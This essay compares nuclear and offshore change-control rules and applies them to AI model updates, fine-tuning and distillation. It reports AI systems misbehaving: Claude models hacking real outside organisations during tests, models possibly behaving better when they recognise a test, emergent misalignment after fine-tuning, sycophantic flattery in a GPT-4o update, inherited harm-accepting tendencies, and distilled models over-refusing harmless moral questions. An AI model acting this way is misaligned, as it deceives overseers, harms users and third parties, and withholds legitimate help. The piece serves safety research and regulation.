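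Norway has no safety case for the regulator to accept. Under section 25 of its Management Regulations, an operator must obtain consent from the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority for steps that include a facility's first use, major modifications, a change of purpose, and use beyond the lifetime or assumptions on which the earlier consent rested. The authority treats consent as an expression of confidence that the operator can carry out the activity within the regulations, so the operator remains responsible for the design. "Major" is no more exact than "material", but the lifetime condition is easy to apply because an operator knows when a platform designed for 25 years has passed that age.

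### Effects and arguments

Under 50.59, an engineer starts with the change and compares its predicted effects with the analyses in the safety analysis report, using the eight criteria. Under regulation 24, the engineer starts with the argument for accepting the installation and considers whether it still holds after the change. The two approaches often lead to the same answer. A slightly slower valve probably needs no consent under either rule, while a new high-pressure gas line beside a control room would need it under both.

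The offshore test is better at catching changes that don't make any single result worse. Closing a platform is the clearest example, because each step may remove a hazard, and a change with only good effects would screen out under 50.59. The offshore test can also catch reorganisations, because an operator has to treat a large enough change in management as potentially material. The nuclear rule covers procedures described in the safety analysis report, and other NRC rules deal with matters such as staffing and quality assurance, but a company could contract out much of its maintenance without any of the eight criteria obviously applying.

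The offshore test might also have caught the problem at San Onofre, where the nuclear criterion on methods did not cover the faulty flow calculation. The engineers would have had to explain why anyone believed that vibration would not destroy the tubes, and whether that explanation still applied to longer rows of tubes with redesigned bars.

They might not have given the right answer. They thought the new design was an improvement, and engineers who believe that can easily conclude that the old argument still holds, or is even stronger.

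The nuclear rule is better at catching the gradual use of margin. An operator that adopts a more favourable calculation, gaining 5 pounds per square inch of room under a pressure limit, needs the NRC's approval under 50.59. Offshore, only a number in the argument would change slightly, and the operator could reasonably decide that the argument's basis hadn't changed. The same applies to a dose or a fire that gets slightly worse with each change. The Australian trigger for a series of modifications is meant to address this problem, but an operator still has to notice that the modifications add up to a significant change.

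It is also easier for an inspector to show that a nuclear operator misapplied its test than that an offshore operator did. If the dose in an accident rises to 31 rem and the guideline value is 30, the nuclear operator clearly needed consent. To show that an offshore operator wrongly classed a change as immaterial, HSE has to argue about what a reasonable reader would have taken to be the basis of the safety case. HSE's note for inspectors also tells them to enforce the duty to follow the safety case only for significant matters, not for details that pose no serious risk. This is sensible, but it means that few borderline decisions will ever be tested.

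Both tests fail if the original safety basis is poor, and a vague safety case is a particular problem offshore. If the document merely asserts that the platform has "robust procedures and a competent crew", almost no change could contradict it.

### Is "material" too vague?

Operators complain that they can't tell in advance which changes the regulator will consider material. OEUK acknowledges in its guidance that the decision "can be challenging", and McKay and Sentance report that the industry wanted a more consistent approach from both operators and the regulator. An operator that submits a change unnecessarily spends months and money on paperwork, while one that wrongly goes ahead without submitting may have to stop using equipment it has already paid for.

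Operators who are unsure whether a change is material can ask the regulator. OEUK encourages them to consult HSE while they are deciding, and says its examples are meant to make that discussion easier. McKay and Sentance advise operators to approach the regulator early and find out how it interprets the term. NOPSEMA also invites operators to discuss changes they are unsure about. It tells them to state in the safety case which types of change they will handle themselves and which they will submit, so that the regulator sees this division before anyone relies on it.

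An operator can design a project to stay just under an exact threshold, and the 10 percent allowance on accident frequency in effect shows a company how far it can go. A conversation between the regulator and the operator is harder to game. The NRC's old "unreviewed safety question" shows what can happen when a regulator and its operators don't settle the meaning of vague wording by talking.

But consultation only helps an operator that has doubts. Edison had held that its replacement generators didn't need an amendment for physical changes, so it is hard to see what would have prompted it to ask. The three months a submission takes also give an operator a reason not to have doubts. McKay and Sentance recommend planning the checks on safety-critical equipment to minimise material changes. That is good project management, but it reflects the same incentive that led Edison to specify a generator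 it could install without NRC approval.

Answers given in private meetings don't help the next operator unless somebody collects them, so a shared list of graded examples matters. Lists like OEUK's take years of cases to build. Britain has a few hundred offshore installations, most of them similar, and its operators and inspectors have dealt with each other since the 1990s. A regulator that adopted the word "material" without that history would have to answer most questions from scratch, and its early answers would probably be inconsistent.

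## What an AI model's safety basis would have to contain

A reactor engineer who wants to change a valve checks the change against the safety analysis report, and an offshore platform operator checks a new pipeline against the platform's accepted safety case. Companies that update AI models publish many documents about them, but it isn't obvious which one could serve as the reference for checking an update.

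The most familiar safety document for AI models is the system card, which developers publish with a new model to describe the tests they ran and the results. A system card often leaves unclear which results the release decision depended on, so a reader who learns that one score has since risen from 6 to 9 can't tell whether the change matters.

The European Union's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires a model report explaining why the developer considers the model's risks acceptable, how much safety margin remains, and under which foreseeable conditions that explanation would stop holding. An offshore operator needs almost the same list of conditions to recognise a material change. The developer sends the report to the EU's AI Office and must update it in some circumstances, but can release the model without waiting for the office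 to accept the report.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, comes closest to a safety case. Its chapter on misalignment, which means a model acting on aims its developer did not intend, contains eight numbered claims. Anthropic argues, for instance, that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities" and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It also lists ways the argument could be wrong, such as sudden changes in ability as models get larger. But the report covers the company's models as of 15 July 2026, not a single product with its own prompt, tools and filters. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 after that date, so an engineer editing its system prompt would find nothing in the report to compare the edit with.

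A usable safety basis would need the argument from a safety case, the results from a system card and the expiry conditions from an EU model report. It would also need an exact record of the configuration the developer tested, which none of those documents reliably provides.

### An invented licensed model

The following example is invented, including all its numbers. A regulator has licensed an AI model on the strength of a safety case with three claims:

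| Claim in the invented case | Limit | Measured before licensing |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't reliably carry out long hacking tasks | Solves fewer than 10 of 100, at a fixed budget | 6 |
| The model rarely answers dangerous biology requests | Answers no more than 10 of 1,000 | 5 |
| The model acts only through approved tools | Five listed tools, with every call logged | Five tools, every call logged |

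The developer argues that a model that fails more than nine in ten long hacking tasks could not run a serious attack by itself, that so few answers to the biology requests would give a would-be poisoner little help, and that staff can use the log to spot and stop anything else. The case also records the weights, the system prompt, the scaffolding, the computing budget for each hacking task, the 1,000 biology requests and the rules for deciding what counts as an answer.

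Each claim depends on a different part of the service. The model's weights and scaffolding determine whether it can hack. Its training, its system prompt and a filter together determine how often it refuses to discuss pathogens. Ordinary software, which an engineer can read line by line, restricts the model to five tools.

### Translating the nuclear terms

Four notions do most of the work in the nuclear rule, and each has a rough counterpart in the invented case.

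| Nuclear term | Counterpart in the invented case |
|---|---|
| Design function | Blocking biology answers, limiting the model to five tools, logging calls |
| Accident previously analysed | A hacker or poisoner using the model, or the model misusing a tool |
| Barrier limit | 10 of 100 hacking tasks, 10 of 1,000 biology requests |
| Method of analysis | The two capability tests, with their prompts, budget and scoring rules |

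The idea of a design function suits the third claim well, because a change that let some calls go unlogged would clearly be adverse to the logging software's function. The first claim is harder, because it relies on something the model can't do. The NRC's guidance treats a loss of capability as adverse, so applying it to the invented model would screen out an update that made the model better at long programming tasks, even though that is the update most likely to break the hacking claim. An AI rule would need a different definition, such as that a change is adverse if it could move a measured result toward its limit.

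Another problem with the second claim is that the weights used for refusing are also used for many other tasks. An engineer who repaints a valve can see from a drawing that the paint is nowhere near the mechanism, but a developer that fine-tunes a model to sound friendlier has no equivalent drawing to show that the training left its refusals unchanged.

AI companies' equivalent of an "accident previously analysed" is a threat model, a description of how a model could lead to serious harm. Reactor operators can estimate how often each accident would happen, and the 10 percent allowance depends on that estimate. But the frequency of hacking attacks depends on how many people attempt them, and a more capable model may well attract more attackers. Companies have also mostly avoided saying how much risk they would accept. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray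 and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies, and all scored below 25 percent for defining a tolerable level of risk. Most scored near zero for commitments to look for risks they hadn't already identified.

That second result weakens the criterion on new types of accident, since an operator can only compare a change with the accidents on its list. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of real outside organisations during hacking tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. A developer that listed only the ways the public might misuse a released model would have missed these accidents, because they happened during testing.

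An AI model's safety basis could include barrier limits like a nuclear plant's, but they would mean much less. A containment building's pressure limit is based on knowledge of steel and concrete, whereas nobody knows whether a model that solves 10 of 100 hacking tasks is close to dangerous. Sometimes tests can't even establish the upper limit of a model's abilities. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks shortly before the model's release and could not establish an upper bound on what it could do (METR 2026).

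The wording of a result also matters when the result lies near a threshold. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the report was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two, and it remarked that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A nuclear operator that calculates a pressure of 49 against a limit of 50 at least has a defensible figure for the error in its calculation.

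The concept of a method of analysis carries over best to AI models. A capability test is a method for estimating what a model will do, so the rule against changing the method and the plant together also applies to changing the test and the model together.

A model may behave differently when its input looks like a test, whereas a containment building behaves the same whether or not anyone is calculating its pressure. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute disagree about why models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in the institute's testing. One explanation is better training, and the other is that the models recognised the test. If the second is right, an update can improve the measured result by making the model better at spotting tests. In nuclear terms, the plant change would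 have altered the method of analysis without anyone documenting it.

### Keeping the case current

Safety engineers treat a safety case as a document that lasts from a system's early design to its decommissioning. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticizes writers on AI safety cases for borrowing the term but not this practice. In most of that literature, the developer argues at release that it tested the model and found nothing too dangerous. The paper contrasts this with aircraft engines. Manufacturers test engines by firing birds into them, but an engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and the bird test confirms only part of that safety.

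What the safety case contains matters for change control. If it explains why a design is safe, an engineer can look up which features the explanation depends on and check whether a change affects them. If it consists of test results, those results apply only to the weights the developer tested, so the only option after retraining is to run the tests again.

The margins in Buhl and colleagues' hypothetical safety case are a partial answer, because the case expires once the developer has used them up. They set the margin for further training at 10 percent of the computing used in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. For their hypothetical model, which took 10^26 operations to pre-train, the margin would be about 10^25 operations. The condition is easy to check because developers know how much computing they use, but a small amount of training for a bad purpose could do more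 harm than a large amount for a good one.

Anthropic's first attempt at such a document, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), estimated a very low but not negligible risk that the company's models would take misaligned actions leading to a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic argued this also held for future models within a stated scope. After a change, the developer would only have to show that the new model fell within that scope for the argument to still apply.

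AI developers could also copy a technique from makers of self-driving vehicles. Under UL 4600, an American standard for such vehicles, a company ties measurable indicators to the claims in its safety case and monitors those indicators on the road. The hypothetical developer could do this by sampling real conversations each week and counting how many dangerous biology requests the model answered.

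Feakins and colleagues want safety cases to be dynamic, and they object to proposals to turn them into fixed standards. But a consent rule needs a fixed reference to compare a change with. Offshore safety cases can be revised and still provide that reference, because the accepted text stays in force while the regulator considers a material revision.

### Whether AI companies have a baseline

The argument for borrowing change control from reactors and offshore platforms assumes that a baseline exists, that somebody can judge a change's effect before release, that the developer can be trusted to screen its own changes, and that a regulator can check its work.

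Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes the strongest objection to the first. She writes that companies don't produce structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A regulator could still accept a document full of looser claims, but they would be too vague for a later change to contradict.

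In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research, but found the evidence in Anthropic's February report inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR instead based its conclusion on its own tests and on the lack of any public report, since the model's release, that it had automated a major field.

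In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reached a similar verdict on the misalignment chapter of the August report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

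If METR had been the regulator, it would have accepted both conclusions but not much of the reasoning behind them. This complicates a test like the offshore one, which refers to the basis on which the regulator accepted the case. The October verdict rested on the model's limited ability, so a large gain in ability would be the change that mattered most. A developer that consulted only its own report might worry just as much about a change to its monitoring.

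A regulator could fix part of this by stating its reasons when it accepts a case. It could also accept narrower claims. The three in the invented case are specific enough for a tester to check, but only because they leave out misalignment almost entirely, so the baseline would be solid for some dangers and missing for others. American reactor operators worked with incomplete safety analysis reports for decades, and the NRC still found 50.59 worth having. But the gaps in those reports mostly concerned pumps and pipes that somebody could inspect.

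### Judging a change before release

A developer usually can't calculate what a round of training will do to a model the way an engineer can calculate what a slower valve will do to a reactor's fuel, so the developer has to train the model and measure the result.

The measurements are noisy. Suppose an update doubles the invented model's true success rate on hacking tasks from 6 to 12 percent, which is above the limit. If it has the same independent chance of solving each task, the updated model will still pass about 23 percent of the time by solving fewer than 10 of 100 tasks. The unchanged model will fail about one time in 13. With 1,000 tasks and a limit of 100, the updated model would pass only about 2 percent of the time. But long hacking tasks are expensive to write, and METR said after its Mythos 5 tests that it would need more hard tasks to set a bound by testing alone.

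Some of the most persuasive evidence also becomes available only after release, so a developer cannot include it when applying for consent. In its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, METR (2026) said it was more confident in its conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without serious trouble.

The question in change control is easier to answer than the one in licensing. The developer has to show whether the new version differs from the old one in the respects that the safety case relies on, not how dangerous it is in absolute terms. It can run both versions on the same tasks several times to compare them. It can also release the update to a small group of users first and keep the old version ready, which is hardly possible when replacing a 640-ton steam generator. None of this helps if the model behaves well only when it recognises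 a test, which remains a problem for claims about misalignment.

### Trusting the developer to screen

Under 50.59, the operator decides which changes the regulator will review, so the rule works only as well as the operator understands its own plant.

Anthropic, which publishes more about its mistakes than most of its competitors, has had gaps in its knowledge of which safeguards were running. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters were missing from contractors' exchanges with its models for eleven months. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that the company had not noticed the gap earlier and that it downgraded its previous rating for the risk involved. The same problem occurred at Millstone, where the safety document described one arrangement while the plant ran another. No screening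 question would have caught Anthropic's gap, because nobody there thought the protection described in its safety report was missing.

Anthropic's search for past hacking incidents had a similar weakness. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and reported three incidents in July. In August, while gathering material to show METR, it found a set of transcripts it had missed, which contained a fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

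A developer under commercial pressure might also screen changes too leniently, as critics thought Edison did. Most AI companies lack the internal checks that a reactor has. Stelling and colleagues scored seven of the 12 companies zero for involving internal auditors, whereas most American reactors must have an on-site review group. Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in any detail.

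Still, somebody has to screen the changes, and no regulator could examine them all as fast as AI companies make them. Anthropic's fourth incident came to light because an outsider was about to look at the records. This supports letting developers do the screening, as long as outsiders regularly read the results. It also supports requiring developers to confirm periodically that the service still matches its safety basis.

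### Whether a regulator could check

Jurkovic and colleagues based their October review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and describe it as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the text, but did neither. METR made minor edits after hearing from the company but changed none of its conclusions. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone relying only on published documents would have judged the company too favourably.

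Outside evaluators are getting better access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models and non-public information. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff were getting nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over what they published about risk. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could publish its conclusions, but readers have to take them largely on trust.

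That objection is weaker against a regulator than against a nonprofit. A regulator can read trade secrets without publishing them and can refuse consent, whereas METR depends on an invitation. But these powers don't guarantee a competent review. At San Onofre, the NRC had every power it needed but gave the generator paperwork to an inexperienced inspector. An AI regulator would have to hire people who can tell a good capability test from a bad one, and it would be competing for them with the companies it supervised.

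The remaining difficulty, which Cotra raises, is that even a well-staffed regulator with full access would lack a settled way to measure misalignment. The narrower claims would be easier to check. For the second claim in the invented case, an inspector could write 1,000 new biology requests, send them to the model through an ordinary customer account, and count how many it answers.

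## Fine-tuning and distillation

Fine-tuning and distillation both produce new weights. In the invented case, the 6 hacking tasks and the 5 biology answers are results for the weights that the developer recorded, so after either kind of training it has a model that nobody has measured. When reactor engineers argue that a small modification has little effect, they are usually right. The developer might argue the same about a little training on harmless material, but the evidence from AI models is much less reassuring.

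### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. When asked about unrelated subjects, the resulting model sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. A version trained on secure code did not. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment". *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that it appeared in 20 percent of answers to eight questions that Betley's team had picked afterwards for showing interesting behaviour, and in 6 percent of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. The 6 percent figure is fairer because those questions were not chosen for their results.

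Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) then showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that insecure code was not a special case. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, with answers that were correct, blatantly wrong or subtly wrong. Every wrong set made the model misaligned on a test of 44 unrelated questions, and the correct sets did not. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than blatantly wrong ones, and a reviewer is more likely to miss them.

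The same team mixed good and bad examples in different proportions. Their test detected misalignment once a quarter of the health examples or three quarters of the code examples were bad. But when only 5 percent were bad and the test score was still zero, a pattern of activity inside the network had already strengthened. The team had linked this pattern to villainous characters in the model's original training text. So a model can pass a test after it has begun to change. In this case, about 120 examples of secure code were enough to bring the misaligned model almost back to normal.

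Other researchers have found the effect less dependable. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then tested 12 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), collecting over a million responses. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion parameters (individual weights), showed the effect in both of their training runs. The misalignment appeared late in training. Stopping earlier avoided it in five of the seven runs where it arose, while the model kept at least 90 percent of the skill it was meant to learn.

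Where emergent misalignment does appear, the rates are substantial. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), fine-tuning on bad advice misaligned all four models tested, at rates from about 17 to 35 percent. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 26.8 percent after training on bad medical advice, 34.5 percent for financial advice and 27.3 percent for sports advice, each out of 1,344 answers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) traces one apparently instant cure mostly to a difference in the length of the training answers, and calls the whole phenomenon brittle. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) compared eight models and 13 training sets and found that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways.

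The sceptical results are nearly as much of a problem for change control as the original one. If the outcome depends on the length of the training answers, the size of the model and when training stops, an engineer can't predict it by reading the training data. But in all these experiments the misaligned models had learned from deliberately bad data, which no company would knowingly use to update a product.

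### Safeguards after harmless training

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model less safe. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) showed that GPT-3.5 Turbo and the open-weight Llama 2 answered more harmful requests after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions and replies. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) at Canada's National Research Council fine-tuned two small open-weight models on two general-purpose sets of 14,624 examples, repeating each run five times with different random seeds. They saved 150 versions and tested them on 440 unsafe requests. In every case, fine-tuning made the models substantially more willing to help with these requests. Most of the effect disappeared when they trained one model on its own answers to the same questions, so the cause seems to be unfamiliar material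 rather than training itself.

How much fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals depends on the combination of model and data. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open-weight models on harmless material from up to five fields and averaged the results of seven tests of whether each model refused harmful requests. Refusals fell in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and field and stayed level in the other.

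| Training material | Fall in refusals, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Mathematics (4 models) | 0 to 5.6 |
| Programming (4 models) | 0.3 to 64.5 |
| General instructions (4 models) | 26.4 to 44.2 |
| Medicine (2 models) | 15.7 to 23.8 |
| Law (2 models) | 28.4 to 35.9 |

Training on the same programming data barely changed one model's refusal rate for harmful requests but cut another's from 78 percent to 14 percent. Refusal rates also varied by test. After medical training, one model refused 80 percent of harmful requests in one test and 22 percent in another.

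Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning does not always make models less safe. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues from the same Canadian institute fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets and asked them 1,840 unsafe questions. Safety usually fell at first and then recovered. The two largest models ended about as safe as they had begun, one smaller model improved and only the smallest got worse. The team also found errors in the safety scoring. Models trained on multiple-choice questions had started answering dangerous questions with a single letter, and the scoring software marked many of those letters as unsafe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts and found no significant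 overall difference in safety. Seven of the medical models were safer and the rest were not.

Together, the studies show that nobody can yet predict whether a particular fine-tuning run will weaken a model's safeguards, or by how much, though they don't show that every run does.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 one of OpenAI's own updates went wrong in this way, and the company published an unusually full account of it. On 24 and 25 April it released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The release note described better use of memories, better problem-solving in science and "subtle changes to the way it responds". The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

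OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came about. OpenAI shapes a model partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The company tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into one model. For this update, the adjustments included fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy (flattering and agreeing with users) in check.

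| Check before release | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Tests of mathematics, programming, chat and personality | Generally good results |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Safety tests, mostly about malicious users | Nothing that stopped the release |
| Hands-on sessions with expert staff | Some said the behaviour felt slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | OpenAI had none in its release process |

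OpenAI released the update on the strength of its metrics despite the unease of a few testers, and later called that the wrong decision. Staff monitored the update for two days, and by Sunday 27 April they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they edited the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

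One of the company's lessons was headed "There's no such thing as a 'small' launch". The company promised to treat personality and behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, to add sycophancy tests, to let volunteers try some updates early, and to announce even subtle updates.

A rule like 50.59 would have helped only if OpenAI's safety basis had covered sycophancy. The company's Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave, did discourage it. If the Model Spec had counted as part of the safety basis, avoiding sycophancy would have been something like a design function. The person screening the update would then have had to answer in writing whether a reward for pleasing users could undermine that function, which it fairly obviously could.

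Assessing each change separately, as the nuclear industry does, would have made matters worse if OpenAI had done nothing else, because each change looked fine on its own. Training changes all end up in one set of weights, so the developer also has to test them together. Going back to an earlier version restores that version's behavior, including any flaws. According to To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*, the March version that OpenAI brought back was still sycophantic.

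### What a student model inherits

In distillation, a developer has a teacher model answer many questions and trains a student model to produce the same answers. The student can also write its own answers for the teacher to score. Developers then check that the student has gained the ability they wanted. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out that these checks don't cover safety behaviour that may also have transferred.

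In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of the same teacher model, one inclined to avoid harming people and one inclined to accept harm for the sake of a goal. Both answered ordinary science questions, and the researchers kept only the questions that every version had answered correctly. They trained student models on these answers, which contained no harmful requests or refusals, and then put the students in charge of imaginary operations where the efficient choice risked hurting somebody. One student avoided the harm in 58.7 percent of cases after learning from the cautious teacher and in 31.0 percent after learning from the other. A second student's figures were 51.5 and 28.1 percent.

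Standard tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests showed no consistent difference between the students and no significant difference between the teachers. A developer that relied on those tests would have concluded that the two products were equally safe. Further safety training with preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, made the students more cautious but didn't remove the gap, while fine-tuning on safety examples made them less cautious. Inheritance was much weaker with a second family of teachers, and one student hardly changed at all, so it is a risk but doesn't always happen.

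A student can also lose safeguards it had before distillation. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless tasks made students more likely to comply with harmful requests. Sometimes distilled models do better on one safety measure and worse on another. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), distilled models leaked private information in 50 percent of cases under one kind of attack, compared with 97 percent for ordinary models, but refused 32 percent of harmless moral questions, compared with 0.5 percent for ordinary models.

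Cloud and colleagues reported "subliminal learning" in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes their design. Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any output containing anything but numbers and trained a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student became more likely to say a cat, even though its training data contained only numbers.

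Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment on open-weight models, usually with 10,000 lists of numbers, and concluded that the effect is fragile. It vanished when they retrained all the weights instead of using LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights and takes less computation. It also depended on the system prompt. One student named the wolf in 9 percent of answers before training. After training, it did so in 50 percent of answers under the system prompt used in training and 20 percent under a different one. These results make an accident through subliminal learning unlikely in an open-weight model. But the original effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

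Distillation can transfer unsafe habits in the same way as harmless ones, such as a fondness for cats. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) describes a student model that scored about as well as before on general knowledge and mathematics. It leaned toward destructive actions when its instructions were ambiguous, though it still mostly obeyed explicit prohibitions. The paper argues for testing both the teacher and student models, because inspecting the training data isn't enough.

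### Whether a distilled model needs its own safety case

Suppose the hypothetical developer distils a cheaper student from its licensed model and puts it behind the same service. Customers see the same product, and the system prompt, filter, tools and log don't change. The argument for treating the student as a replacement part is that American nuclear operators installed 640-ton steam generators as changes to an existing plant. The argument for treating it as a new system is that none of the old test results apply to it. It may even have started from a different base model, with a different training history.

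Whether a distilled student counts as a change or needs its own case should depend on what the accepted case relied on. The three claims in the invented case concern measured results and a list of tools, so the developer could repeat the measurements and treat the student as a change. If the case had also argued that the model knows little about pathogens because the developer kept certain texts out of its training, a student with a different training history would need a new argument. A student that supports a new product, with different users and tools, should have its own case. The student is not an equivalent part in any of these situations, because nobody has shown that it fails in the same ways as its teacher.

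Suppose the student solves 3 of the 100 hacking tasks, answers 5 of the 1,000 biology requests and uses the five approved tools. It meets none of the eight nuclear criteria, and the offshore argument still holds. But the student might have inherited a readiness to accept harm, as some of Tang and Yen's students did. Neither test would detect this, because the invented case includes no claim about how the model chooses when its task conflicts with somebody's safety. Regulators would have to ask for that claim when they first accept a case.

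A student model distilled from a stronger, unlicensed model may solve more hacking tasks than the model it replaces, even though the company sells it as the cheaper version.

### From 5 answers to 9

Suppose the developer fine-tunes the invented model to sound friendlier, and afterwards it answers 9 of the 1,000 biology requests instead of 5, still under the limit of 10. Because fine-tuning could weaken refusals, the change screens in for a 50.59 evaluation. The result depends on which of the nuclear rules the regulator has borrowed.

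| Rule | What it allows here | A rise from 5 to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| A malfunction may become up to twice as likely | 10 answers | Go ahead |
| A dose may use up a tenth of the remaining margin | 5.5 answers | Needs consent |
| A barrier may not pass its limit | 10 answers | Go ahead |
| Offshore, the accepted argument must still hold | No number | Probably go ahead |

The nuclear industry chose these allowances for pumps and radiation doses, and nothing about biology requests makes any of them correct. An offshore engineer would ask whether nine answers still give a would-be poisoner little help, which is a better question because someone has to read the answers to settle it. Four extra replies on unrelated subjects may not matter, but four that cover successive stages of one process could invalidate the safety argument even though the count is still below 10.

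All of this assumes that the model has changed, and a test of 1,000 requests is barely enough to show that. If the training had no effect on refusals and the developer wrote new requests for the second test, chance alone would split a total of 14 answers between the two tests at least as unevenly as 9 and 5 about 42 percent of the time.

The strict rule works poorly here because it allows 5.5 answers, so one extra answer forces an application. If the true rate is 5 in 1,000, repeating the test on the unchanged model would give 6 or more about 38 percent of the time. The doubling rule can instead miss a model that is over the limit. A model with a true rate of 12 in 1,000 would still score 10 or fewer about a third of the time.

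A developer needs about 6,800 requests per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 5 and 9 answers per 1,000 requests, at the usual standard of statistical significance. Detecting the half-answer rise that the strict rule forbids would take roughly 330,000 per version. Testing both versions on the same requests removes some of the noise, but the developer could end up training its model to refuse those particular requests.

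Software usually decides which replies count as answers, and it can make mistakes. If it wrongly flags 1% of about 1,000 refusals, it adds about 10 false answers to a true count of 5. A person therefore has to read the flagged replies, which is feasible when there are only a few dozen.

A regulator therefore has to set the size of the test along with the limit, and decide who bears the uncertainty. The Nuclear Energy Institute's allowance for increases that nobody can discern would reward the developer with the smallest test. The regulator could reverse that incentive by requiring the developer to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the true rate is below 10 in 1,000. With 7,000 requests, a model that answers 35 passes, because the upper bound is about 6.6 in 1,000. A model that answers 63 has an upper bound of about 11 and needs consent. The original result of 5 answers to 1,000 requests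 would also fail, because its upper bound is about 10.5. The regulator made the mistake of accepting a test at licensing that was too small to support the limit.

### Whether all fine-tuning should screen in

No developer can currently rule out an adverse effect from fine-tuning, so the NRC's guidance, read literally, screens in every fine-tune. NEI 96-07 sets a precedent for screening in a whole class of changes, those that fundamentally alter how staff perform or control a design function. Screening in is less of a burden than it sounds, because the developer has to run its tests and record its reasons but needs consent only if the results meet one of the criteria.

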